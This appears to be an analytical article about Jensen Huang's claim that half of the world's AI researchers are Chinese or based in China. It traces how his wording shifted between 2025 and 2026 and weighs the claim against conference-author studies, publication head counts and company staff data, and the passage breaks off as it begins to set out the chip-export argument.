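# Jensen Huang's claim that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese

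## What Huang said, and how the wording changed

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run most of the world's large AI models. Since spring 2025 he has repeatedly said that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, or that half are in China, mostly while arguing against US limits on what Nvidia may sell there. These are different claims, because a researcher who grew up in Wuhan and works at OpenAI in San Francisco counts towards only the first.

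Nvidia started in 1993 with graphics processors for video games. The same processors suit the arithmetic behind neural networks, and the company now sells them by the rack. In an October 2025 interview published by Citadel Securities (2025), Huang described a single unit that weighs two tons and costs about $3 million. Customers program these machines through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which ties their code to Nvidia's chips. So the company has a direct interest in where the world's AI programmers are and whose hardware they learn on. Huang likes to describe AI as a stack of layers, with energy and chips at the bottom and models and applications at the top. Nvidia's chip business depends on the people who build the layers above it.

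US export controls forbid the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China and some other countries, or require a licence for it. The Biden administration restricted Nvidia's best AI chips in 2022, so Nvidia designed a processor that met the new limits (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration also restricted the H20, a weakened chip of this kind made for China. Fortune (2025) reported in early May that Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion hit from the blocked sales, the figure Huang used in interviews that month. Nvidia finally booked a smaller charge of $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. According to NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company failed to ship another $2.5 billion of H20 orders that quarter, and it expected the Chinese market for such chips to grow to nearly $50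 billion.

### The statements, April 2025 to July 2026

Huang used the figure at least as early as 30 April 2025, three weeks after the H20 restriction, at the Hill and Valley Forum, a meeting of technology executives and lawmakers at the US Capitol. (The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN ran the remark on 1 May but also dated the event to 30 April.) A moderator asked what the US government had to do to win the AI race. In an unofficial and partly machine-edited transcript, Millionaire Retail Investors' *Jensen Huang on AI Factories, Physical AI, and the Future of Work* (2025), Huang answers that the thing to understand about the technology is intellectual capital, and continues, "50% of the world's AI researchers are Chinese." He wants Americans to take this into account, but he draws no conclusion about chip sales and moves on to energy. King and Hordern (2025) report in *Nvidia CEO urges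 Trump to change rules for AI chip exports* that he pressed for looser export rules the same day.

The wording shifts most clearly in Huang's interview with the technology newsletter Stratechery on 19 May, after a keynote speech in Taiwan. Early in *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), he repeats that half of the world's AI researchers "are Chinese" and adds that nobody is going to hold them back. Moments later he invites the reader to walk the aisles of Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind and notice how many of the researchers there come from China, so "Chinese" here has to include people who work in San Francisco and London. But when he turns to trade, he says it makes no sense for America to stay out of "the Chinese market, where 50% of the developers are".

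Huang's figure is still half, but it now refers to developers in the Chinese market rather than to Chinese researchers. He doesn't explain how the two claims are connected. If the Chinese half of the world's researchers includes those at Anthropic, then some of that half work outside the Chinese market, and one would need a separate count to know how many.

On the 28 May earnings call, Huang raised the subject himself in his opening remarks to investors, which makes this statement harder to dismiss as loose talk than one made in a long conversation. While discussing the H20 ban and the loss of a $50 billion market, he said that half of the world's AI researchers were "based there", and that whichever platform won the Chinese market would therefore be well placed to lead the rest of the world. This is plainly a claim about where the researchers are.

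In July Huang gave the figure in Washington and Beijing within a few days. In Washington he was speaking on Memos to the President, a podcast produced by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with US technology policy. He had met President Trump the day before, and the host asked what advice he had for the president. Huang replied that the first job of any computing platform is to win all the developers, and that "50% of the world's AI developers are in China". The Singju Post (2025) has the full exchange, from an episode dated 14 July. He added that AI developers are now coming up in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and the Middle East as well, because every company and industry wants to use AI. The developers he describes are a much wider group than AI researchers.

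A day later he was in Beijing for a supply chain expo, where he said that Nvidia was "doing our best" to serve the Chinese market (Fortune, 2025). He also spoke about AI researchers again. *China home to 50% of world's AI researchers*, a report from Beijing in Malaysia's Sarawak Tribune, paraphrases him as noting that China "is the home of" half of them. He was praising his hosts, and he also complimented the country's start-ups and cloud companies.

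By the autumn Nvidia's position in China had collapsed. The US government had agreed in August to license some sales in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese regulators had reportedly told companies not to buy, and Huang put Nvidia's share of the market at zero, down from 95%. He told institutional investors at the Citadel Securities event that "China has about 50% of the world's AI researchers", and that it was a mistake not to have them build on American technology. The "about" is one of the few hedges he has attached to the number. Later in October, at Nvidia's conference in Washington, he spoke of developers again. TechRepublic's *Nvidia CEO* (2025), citing Bloomberg, quotes him objecting to "a policy that causes America to lose half of the world's developers", which implies that America already has that half.

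Huang gave the fullest version of the claim on 3 December 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its president, John Hamre, had asked about the technological ecosystem that China was trying to create. In CSIS's transcript, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), Huang replies that he thinks nine of the ten top science and technology schools are now in China. He also says that "50 percent of the world's AI researchers are Chinese" and that China published 70 percent of the previous year's AI patents.

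Huang returns to his April wording but uses it in a different argument. The schools and patents are facts about a country, and he presents them and the researchers together as a description of the ecosystem "in China". He then predicts that China will use "these AI researchers" to build and export a complete stack of its own, from chips to applications. That prediction depends on the researchers being in China, but Huang says only that they are Chinese. A Chinese-born engineer at Google in California would fit that description without helping China build the stack.

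In July 2026 Huang dropped the 50% figure and made a larger claim. IT之家's *黄仁勋：中国AI注定崛起，原因只有一个* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of an interview he gave to Bloomberg on 25 July, quotes him as saying that China may train more AI talent each year than all other countries combined. This claim is about the number of people entering the field each year, while his earlier ones were about the number already in it. A country could train most of each year's new researchers and still have well under half of the total, because many working researchers trained earlier and elsewhere, and some of the new ones will leave the country. Huang seems to have had those who leave in mind, since he added that Silicon Valley has a considerable number of AI researchers from China and that he was glad they could stay. This version distinguishes where researchers come from and where they work more clearly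 than any of his others.

The talent argument was less prominent when Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Senators of both parties questioned him about the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and about sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), sets out three principles for American leadership in AI, none of which depends on how many researchers China has. The first is that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, the conclusion Huang had used the 50% figure to support since May 2025.

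### What the half is a half of

Huang names no study or survey for the figure in any of the passages quoted here, or in his remark on Nvidia's earnings call. A likely origin is a published estimate that 47% of one group of leading AI researchers took their first degree in China. Huang seems to use the number as a rule of thumb rather than a statistic he has looked up. From April to December 2025 he kept saying half, but in different speeches he applied it to the share of the world's AI researchers who are Chinese, the share of them employed in China, and the share of all AI developers who work there. It is unlikely that all three shares are half.

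The share of AI researchers who are Chinese can differ from the share who work in China. Suppose the world has 100 AI researchers and 50 of them are Chinese. If 15 of those 50 work abroad and no foreigners work in China, half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese but only 35% are in China. The two shares would match only if as many foreign researchers worked in China as Chinese researchers worked abroad. A country's share of AI developers can differ from both, because "developer" can mean anyone who builds software on top of an AI model, including people who don't write research papers.

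The two claims are easy to confuse in English, because "Chinese researchers" can mean researchers of Chinese origin or researchers at Chinese institutions, and most speakers never have to say which they mean. Huang also does not seem to choose the wording to suit his audience. He told investors that the researchers are in China both times, on the May call and at Citadel Securities. But Washington policy audiences heard "are Chinese" at the Capitol and at CSIS, and "in China" on the podcast in between. It would be rash to infer a strategy from so few statements. The claim that half of the researchers are Chinese is easier to defend than the claim that half are in China, which is the one that bears on sales to China.

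### How the media carried it

Chinese state media picked up the remark within a day. CGTN's *NVIDIA CEO* (2025) is a few lines long, under a headline saying that the US shouldn't expect a quick win over China in AI. It keeps Huang's wording, that half of the researchers "are Chinese", and also reports his judgement that the two countries are very close. CGTN places these comments after the event at the Capitol, but in the unofficial transcript he gives the figure in an answer on stage, so he may well have said it twice that day. The item doesn't suggest that the half might include people working in America.

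Dao Insights' *50% AI researchers are Chinese* quotes the line from the Stratechery interview in its headline and presents it as a protest against Trump's chip restrictions. This is a fair reading, since much of the interview is about the H20 ban. The article keeps the wording "are Chinese" but does not mention the claim that 50% of developers are in the Chinese market.

Press reports that place half of the world's AI researchers in China, instead of describing them as Chinese, have mostly followed Huang's own words. The Sarawak Tribune used "China home to" instead of "Chinese" in a July headline and in the report below it, but Huang had told investors seven weeks earlier that half of the researchers were "based there". In October, Ma wrote that about half the world's AI researchers are in China, as Huang had told Citadel Securities.

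Chinese coverage of the 2026 remark added to it. The headline on IT之家 (IT Home) translates roughly as "Jensen Huang: China's AI is destined to rise, for one reason only". It leaves out the United States, but in the article Huang says that China is bound to produce excellent AI technology and that he expects both countries to keep advancing, because great researchers find answers whatever their resources.

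Two weeks later, a self-published post on the Sina portal dropped the "may" from IT之家's version, in which Huang had said that China "may" train more people than everyone else. *黄仁勋感叹中国AI人才领跑全球，硬件封锁难阻发展* (来点石锤, 2026) says that Huang marvelled on 9 August that China leads the world in the number of AI specialists it trains. This is probably the July remark with a new date, since the content is close to that of the Bloomberg interview. The post also says that a hardware blockade can only be a short-term obstacle and that one-sided containment will not stop Chinese AI, but it does not make clear which of these views are Huang's.

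## Who counts as Chinese: where researchers studied and where they work

A researcher can count as Chinese by citizenship, ancestry, origin or place of work. The studies that come closest to testing Huang's claim measure only origin and workplace, with origin inferred from where the researcher earned a first degree.

Governments often count by citizenship. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), published in the last week of the Biden administration, found that people without US citizenship made up nearly half of the graduates with AI-relevant doctorates. But under this method, a graduate of Tsinghua University in Beijing who becomes a US citizen after ten years in California is no longer counted as Chinese, even if they still have the same home and job.

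People looking at a photograph or a list of names tend to judge who is Chinese by ancestry. When OpenAI presented an image model on a livestream in April 2026, social media users remarked that at least half of the young Asian researchers around its chief executive, Sam Altman, were ethnically Chinese. The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) reported this in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Counting by ancestry includes people whose families left China generations ago.

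MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) gives an idea of how much difference that makes. MacroPolo, which closed in 2025, was a think tank of the Paulson Institute, which works on US-China relations. It looked at the 2018 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large and selective yearly AI conference. Of 3,824 authors, 1,087 had Chinese surnames. MacroPolo looked up a random 69 of these and estimated that about 955 of the 1,087 had come from China. Counting by surname alone would have put the Chinese share at 28%, compared with 25% when counting by education.

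### Where the first degree misleads

Most later studies count researchers as Chinese-origin if they earned their first degree in China, and as China-based if they work or study at an institution there. Neither label depends on citizenship, although MacroPolo sometimes called people who work outside the country of their first degree "foreign nationals".

Fei-Fei Li, one of the best-known AI scientists in America, grew up in Sichuan but earned her first degree at Princeton. By this rule she is American in origin, although she would count as Chinese if the term meant born or raised in China.

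Kaiming He fits the rule better. According to 凤凰网, he went from Tsinghua to a doctorate in Hong Kong and then to Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he and his colleagues wrote a paper on training very deep neural networks that is, by the journal Nature's count, the most cited research of this century. He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so he is Chinese-origin and US-based. His years in Beijing are harder to classify, because MacroPolo's 2019 study assigned companies to the country of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would count as working for an American institution.

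Yang Zhilin graduated from Tsinghua in 2015, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI in China, the company behind the Kimi models. His origin is the same in any year, but a count by workplace would have placed him in the United States in 2019 and would place him in China today.

The rule can also overcount, since it treats a foreigner who took a first degree in Beijing as Chinese. But MacroPolo thought it was more likely to miss Chinese-born people who had studied in America. If "Chinese" means born in China, the published shares of researchers of Chinese origin are probably a little low.

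### How the studies count

The main estimates all use the same method. Analysts sample authors from the papers NeurIPS accepted in a given year and trace each author's path from first degree through graduate school to current employer. They treat the country of the first degree as the author's origin and the current institution as the workplace, and they count doctoral students as working where they study. These authors are the "elite researchers" in the talent studies, a much narrower group than everyone who works on AI.

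MacroPolo traced 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference who, according to *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, were chosen at random. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) reported the results, and its *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the study for the 2022 conference. NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of submitted papers in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022, and MacroPolo described the authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers.

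Two teams have since applied the method to the 2025 conference. The Economist, in *China is winning the AI talent race*, took a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published a larger count through its China centre in September 2026. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, covers about 40% of that year's 25,677 authors, or exactly 10,280 according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). The career histories come from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses to handle submissions, where researchers enter their own details. The team processed them with AI coding tools and had people check the results, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026).

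| Conference year and study | First degree in China | First degree in US | Work in China | Work in US | Chinese-origin researchers working in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% | 34% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% | 58% |
| 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 46% | – | 27% | 46% | 57% |
| 2025, The Economist | 51% | 12% | 37% | 32% | 68% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 13% | 41% | 34% | 69% |

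The last column is the retention rate. The 58% for 2022 comes from The Economist, and the 18% of authors with American first degrees that year from The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*.

Huang's figure of half is about right for this group if researchers are counted by origin, though slightly low by 2025. It is too high in every row if they are counted by workplace. Even so, the number working in China grew from about a fifth of the American total in 2019 to more than the American total in 2025.

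The Chinese-origin share was much lower among roughly the top 2% of researchers, a group MacroPolo also studied. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) reports that 10% of this group were Chinese-origin in 2019 and 26% in 2022, just behind the American 28%. A claim that half of them were Chinese would therefore have been about double the actual share in 2022. The article's figure of 28% of top researchers working in China refers to the wider top 20%. MacroPolo found that far more of the top 2% worked in the United States than in any other country. Four years earlier, it had found that ten of the 113 authors who gave the conference's most prestigious talks were Chinese-born, and that all ten were at American institutions or about to join one.

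### Why the counts differ

The two studies of the 2025 conference differ by six percentage points on origin and four on workplace. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap on origin. Co-authors often come from the same laboratory, so The Economist's sample of 4,000 researchers is less precise than 4,000 independent draws would be. But even if co-authors always shared an origin, a random sample of 600 papers would have a margin of error of about four points.

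The Economist's shares are lower than Carnegie's for both countries, by origin and by workplace, so it must have assigned more authors to other countries or to no country. Missing information may explain the difference. According to Stan, the authors in Carnegie's sample had full career histories, while The Economist's ranking of countries has an entry marked "NA". If The Economist kept people with unknown histories in its total, every country's share would be slightly lower. Researchers who fill in their OpenReview profiles may also be more often Chinese than those who don't. Either way, it seems fair to treat 51% and 57% as a range.

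Carnegie's figures for 2022 also differ from MacroPolo's, although Carnegie says it used the same method. The origin shares differ by only one point, but Carnegie has 46% of researchers working in the United States that year and MacroPolo has 42%. A possible explanation, though only a guess, is that Carnegie counted the foreign laboratories of Google and Microsoft as American, while MacroPolo went by physical location. That would raise the American share and lower others slightly, which matches the pattern in the table.

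The size of the American decline depends on the baseline. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports Carnegie's figures, in which the US share falls from 46.4% to 34.2%, a drop of 12 points. From MacroPolo's baseline of 42%, the drop is 8 points. China's share rises 13 or 14 points from either baseline.

### One hundred elite researchers

By Carnegie's percentages, 57 of every 100 elite researchers in 2025 took their first degree in China. About 39 of those 57 (69%) work in China, and the other 18 work elsewhere. In total, 41 of the 100 work in China, so about 2 of them took their first degree in another country.

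Only 13 of the 100 took a first degree in the United States, and at Carnegie's American retention rate of 89%, about 12 of them work there. Since 34 of the 100 work in the US, the other 22 or so took their first degrees abroad. The Economist found that about 35% of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, the same share as had an American one. If that share holds for Carnegie's sample, about 12 of the 18 Chinese-origin researchers who work outside China are in the United States.

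Of the 100 researchers in this group, 57 "are Chinese" and 41 "are in China", and most of the difference is people who work for American institutions. If the same 57 started out in China and the same 2 arrived from abroad, China would need a retention rate of about 84% to have half of the 100. That is higher than South Korea's 77%, the second-highest rate in the study, and not far below America's.

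About half of the rapid growth in the China-based share came from China educating more of the world's elite researchers, and about half came from China keeping a larger share of those it educated. In Carnegie's 2022 figures, 46 of every 100 elite researchers were of Chinese origin and 57% of those stayed in China, or about 26. By 2025 the number of Chinese origin had risen to 57. At the 2022 retention rate, 32 or 33 of them would have been in China. The actual number was 39, and the difference is due to higher retention.

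The supply of graduates explains much of the first half. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. The Economist found that nine of the ten universities that produced the most authors at the 2025 conference were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4% of all authors and MIT, the leading American university, for 1%.

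### Who stays and who leaves

MacroPolo calculated in 2020 that if US policy forced all Chinese researchers in America to return home, America would lose 29% of its elite researchers, China would more than double its own number, and the American lead would shrink by two-thirds.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up on the 675 authors in the 2019 sample, of whom exactly 100 were Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had left for other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, more than half of them at large ones such as Google and Nvidia, and 40 were professors.

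With a sample of 100, the true rate could easily be several percentage points higher or lower, but a mass return to China would still have shown up. The ten who left are few but important. Yang Zhilin and one other founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

Fewer Chinese researchers now go abroad in the first place. Careers seem to divide at graduate school. MIT Technology Review reports from MacroPolo's 2022 data that 80% of elite researchers who attended graduate school in the US stayed there to work, and 90% of those who attended it in China stayed in China. By 2025, according to The Economist, about three-fifths of Chinese graduates in the sample had continued their studies at home. A new cohort that studies at home can raise China's retention rate quickly, even if nobody already settled in the US moves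 back.

Chinese researchers who study abroad now return more often than before. The Economist found that 12% of Chinese-origin authors with a foreign graduate degree were back in China in 2019 and 28% in 2025. These figures seem slightly at odds with the 87 who stayed, but the groups are different. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already at American institutions in 2019, while The Economist's figure covers degrees from every foreign country and includes recent graduates. Most of those who return may do so soon after finishing their studies.

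Researchers stay in China or return partly for jobs. Damien Ma told reporters that pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI is now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, The News International reports. The Economist's interviewees mentioned being close to family. Chinese researchers also face pressures in the United States. A 2020 presidential order restricts visas for some Chinese graduate students, and Purdue University in Indiana withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. These factors coincided, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

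For each researcher of American origin in China, the Carnegie Endowment counted 30 of Chinese origin in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. It also reports a net loss of 1,729 researchers for China in 2025 and a net gain of 2,145 for the United States. These totals appear to compare where people in the sample took their first degree with where they work now, rather than measure one year's migration. (In a sample of 10,280, the gap between 57% and 41% is roughly 1,700 people.) Someone who left Beijing in 1998 counts toward China's loss as much as someone who left in 2024, so the figure is compatible with more graduates staying in China.

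### What Huang could have known

When Huang said in April 2025 that half of the world's AI researchers were Chinese, MacroPolo's 47% figure had been public for more than a year. The New York Times had covered it in March 2024, and a passage that OODA Loop reproduces says China was generating "almost half the world's top A.I. researchers". Huang's figure is three points higher than MacroPolo's, and his claim covers all AI researchers rather than only the top ones.

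The same study put the share of researchers in China at 28%, so it does not support Huang's statement to investors a month later that half of them were there.

The 2025 conference took place in December, eight months after his first statement, and both counts of its authors came out in 2026. These counts are closer to his figures than the earlier ones. If the shares changed steadily between the 2022 and 2025 conferences, then in April 2025 between 50% and 55% of elite researchers were of Chinese origin and between 35% and 38% worked in China. His first claim was therefore probably accurate for this group when he made it, though he couldn't have known that from published data. His second claim was still well above the estimated share.

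At the pace Carnegie measured from 2022 to 2025, China would employ half of all elite researchers by about the end of 2027. Combining The Economist's lower figure for 2025 with MacroPolo's for 2022 gives a date of around 2030. Both dates assume that the retention rate or the origin share keeps rising as it has, and neither can rise indefinitely.

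## Who counts as an AI researcher

Huang speaks of all the world's AI researchers, but the data closest to his figure cover only authors at one conference. The term could also mean anyone who publishes on AI, or anyone on the technical staff of a company that builds leading models. Huang has also applied the figure to developers, a much larger group. China's share varies by group, and the broadest counts of researchers differ on whether China or the United States has more.

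### Authors at elite conferences

The talent studies count people who published at NeurIPS, which accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The studies weight all of a paper's authors equally, so a doctoral student who ran a few of the experiments counts as much as the professor who led the project. They leave out anyone who published only at other conferences that year, or not at all. Somewhat over half of the researchers counted were of Chinese origin, and about two-fifths worked in China.

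The Economist warns that NeurIPS may overstate China's place in the field. Academics in China often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, and Chinese companies that release their models openly may also encourage their staff to publish. Meanwhile, America's best researchers increasingly work in laboratories that keep their methods secret.

A dispute in 2026 confirmed that Chinese institutions reward these papers. In March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer count papers at that year's NeurIPS as representative achievements in applications for its project funding. It also stopped paying for scholars to attend. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) traces the dispute to a NeurIPS rule on institutions under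 US sanctions. The organisers later said the rule applied only to a specific Treasury list. If many Chinese authors stayed away, data from the 2026 conference will understate China's share of researchers, and comparisons with 2025 will be misleading.

Such rewards may matter less than they seem to, though. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that Chinese researchers kept submitting as many papers to IJCAI, another large AI conference, after the China Computer Federation lowered its ranking.

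The evidence on secrecy is stronger. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Companies alone built 87 of them, and universities alone built one. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of their largest models. In the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of institutions by elite talent, Google came first in 2022 and Peking University in 2025. This change is consistent with Google's researchers now publishing less, but growth at Peking University could also explain it.

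The secretive laboratories have some presence at the conference. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) looked at every accepted paper and noted that many leading authors hold posts at both a university and a major AI company. Kaiming He, for example, works at both MIT and Google DeepMind.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for estimates of how many researchers work in China than for estimates of how many are Chinese. If, for every 100 elite researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's data, another 20 of the same standard work at American laboratories and publish nothing, then adding them would lower the share working in China from 41% to 34%. The Chinese-origin share would fall less, because some of the missing researchers also took their first degrees in China. If 35% of them did, as among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, that share would fall from 57% to 53%.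 It would fall to half only if about 47 researchers were missing, which is more than the 34 in the data who work in the United States.

The NeurIPS data may also understate the Chinese share of AI researchers. Chinese researchers are especially strong in computer vision, which has its own large conferences, and the data leave out those who publish only there.

The Carnegie Endowment defends its choice of NeurIPS partly by arguing that using the same conference each time makes the years comparable. This argument supports the trend in China's share better than the share in any one year, and it works only if the conference's bias stays the same. American laboratories have become more secretive since 2019, so some of China's rise at NeurIPS may come from Americans who stopped publishing.

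### Everyone who publishes on AI

Huang's words fit this group best, but the two main head counts give very different numbers of researchers in the United States, although their numbers for China are almost the same.

One count comes from Digital Science, which runs a large database of research publications. The company's press release, *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), gives a figure of 30,000 active AI researchers in China, in addition to a "massive student and postdoctoral population". By November 2026, 凤凰网 was citing Digital Science for figures of 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States. Including students may explain the increase. The Economist, also drawing on Digital Science, reports that 47% of China's active researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West. Subtracting 47% from 51,000 leaves about 27,000, which is close to the earlier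 figure of 30,000.

Whether to count students depends on the purpose of the total. Doctoral students do much of the research behind AI papers, and the NeurIPS studies include them. But a student may leave research after graduating, so a cohort that is nearly half students is a better indicator of China's future workforce than of its present strength.

Neither the press release nor 凤凰网 defines "active" or gives a world total, so these figures don't give China's share of the world's researchers. For China's 51,000 to be half, the rest of the world could have no more than 51,000. The United States has 14,000, so all other countries together could have no more than 37,000. According to The Economist, Digital Science finds more active researchers in China than in America, Britain and Europe combined. Half could therefore be in China by this count, depending on how many work in countries such as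 India, Japan and South Korea.

However, the American figure looks too low. The Carnegie Endowment's percentages imply that about 8,700 of the 25,677 NeurIPS authors in 2025 worked in the United States. If the country had only 14,000 active AI researchers, more than 60% of them would have had a paper accepted at one selective conference in one year. The same calculation for China gives about 20%. Digital Science's definition probably leaves out many AI researchers in the United States, since the two countries are unlikely to differ so much.

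The other count comes from Dongbi, a data company in Shenzhen, and an office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). They analysed 96,961 papers published between 2015 and 2024 and selected for quality. TMTPost's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) reports that the study found over 63,000 researchers in the United States and 52,000 or 53,000 in China. Peng's *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists dominating the field’s global top* puts the study's total at nearly 200,000, which would give the United States about 32% of the researchers and China about 26%.

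These shares are correct only if the national totals cover the whole decade, as the 200,000 figure does. But TMTPost says China's workforce had grown from under 10,000 to 52,000 by 2024. If the national totals are for a single year, China's current share is higher than 26%.

If 35% of the 63,000 researchers in America took their first degree in China, as at NeurIPS, counting by origin would add about 22,000 to China's total and bring it to 37% of the world. This rough estimate leaves out Chinese-origin researchers in other countries, but there would have to be about 26,000 of them to reach half.

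| Count | Who is included | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Science, from Ellis | Active researchers, apparently without students | 30,000 | – |
| Digital Science, from 凤凰网 | Active researchers, apparently with students | 51,000 | 14,000 |
| Dongbi and UNIDO, from TMTPost | Authors of selected papers, 2015–2024 | 52,000–53,000 | over 63,000 |
| Zeki, from Stanford HAI | Authors and inventors, 2025 | not covered | 220,520 |

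The word "active" probably explains part of the conflict. Someone who published at Google in 2018 and now works on unpublished models at OpenAI belongs in a ten-year count, but may not be active by Digital Science's definition. America had a large AI research community earlier than China did, and more of its members have since moved to secretive companies, so counting only recent authors would lower the American total more. But this can hardly explain the whole gap, since one American total is more than four times the other.

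The definition of an AI paper varies even more. For 2024, Dongbi and UNIDO counted 14,786 papers worldwide, and Digital Science counted 60,000. A third study, focused on AI as a tool for other sciences, counted 273,900 from China alone, according to Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running*. A chemist who uses a neural network to screen molecules might count as an AI researcher in the third study but not in the other two.

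Stanford HAI's figure of 220,520 Americans comes from the data company Zeki, which also looks at people behind patents, datasets and models. Zeki's data leave out China, so they can't support Stanford HAI's statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country.

Dongbi and UNIDO also ranked the top 100 researchers by their papers and citations. Fifty of them work in China and 20 in the United States, and half of those 20, including Fei-Fei Li, are of Chinese descent. China leads this list even though the United States has the most researchers overall in the same study. However, the list is small and depends on Dongbi's proprietary scoring system.

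### Staff of the companies that build leading models

Much of the work on today's leading models never appears in a paper, so counts of authors miss many of the people who do it. In its talent report, the White House based its definition on the work people do, and included machine learning engineers and software engineers at companies like OpenAI alongside research scientists. Applying that definition worldwide would require staff lists from every major company, but the evidence on Chinese staff comes from only a few.

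The Economist looked at 483 people credited as contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, 35% had a Chinese first degree, but the GPT-5 list also includes marketing, design and leadership staff. If those staff made up a third of the list and none had studied in China, the share among the rest would be about 22%. The 15% figure also misses anyone who grew up in China and took every degree abroad.

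The share was much higher on Meta's superintelligence team. The Economist reports that a leaked list of the researchers Meta had recruited by June 2025 described half of them as being from China. This is good evidence that Meta relied heavily on Chinese talent for its most ambitious project. But the list covers a single hand-picked team, so it doesn't show the share at Meta as a whole, let alone in the American industry. "From China" could also refer to birthplace, nationality or education.

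The fullest data concern DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. The Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford, studied the 356 researchers who wrote the company's seven main papers. It found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of those, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. It found no affiliations for the other 85, so the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%.

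Experience abroad was more common among DeepSeek's most prominent researchers. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers are known to have spent their whole careers in China. The 80 authors who had ever had an American affiliation were also the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each. These figures don't necessarily contradict The Economist's finding that none of R1's core contributors held a degree from outside China, because the groups differ and an affiliation can come from a job or a research visit as well as a degree.

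DeepSeek shows that a Chinese company can build a leading model with staff trained mostly in China. But the makeup of its staff doesn't indicate what share of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, since a company in China would probably employ mostly Chinese people anyway.

Output gives a rough idea of China's share of company research. In the Dongbi and UNIDO data, American companies published 10,330 AI papers over the decade and Chinese companies published 5,748, about 36% of the two countries' total. Stanford HAI attributes 50 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to the United States and 30, just under a third, to China. These are counts of papers and models rather than people, and Chinese companies might employ more researchers per model. But they are not evidence that half of the people doing this work are in China.

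### Software developers

None of these head counts include programmers who do no research, so they can't be used to check Huang's statement that half of the world's AI developers are in China.

Employment figures come a little closer. The Vietnamese site Index.vn, citing the magazine ThinkChina, reports that China's information technology (IT) sector had more than 5 million workers in 2023, compared with 2.8 million in the United States. China therefore had about 64% of the two countries' total. But it would have had half of the world's IT workers only if all countries besides China and the United States together had only a little over 2 million. That is implausible, because those countries include India, which awards more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States, according to the White House.

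IT workers are also a poor stand-in for AI developers, because many of them maintain networks or support office software. Stanford HAI instead counts AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and finds 5.6 million. American projects attract the most engagement from users, but engagement doesn't measure how many people worked on a project, and a programmer in Shanghai can contribute to one based in California. Huang's figure for developers could still be right if Chinese programmers take up AI far more often than programmers elsewhere, but neither the employment data nor the GitHub data show this.

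## Does the figure support selling chips to China?

Huang has argued for selling chips to China in many places, most fully in two interviews. One is his May 2025 conversation with Stratechery. The other is from April 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on the subject for more than half an hour. Put together, they give this argument:

1. Half of the world's AI researchers or developers are Chinese, or work in China.
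2. They will keep advancing AI whatever Washington does.
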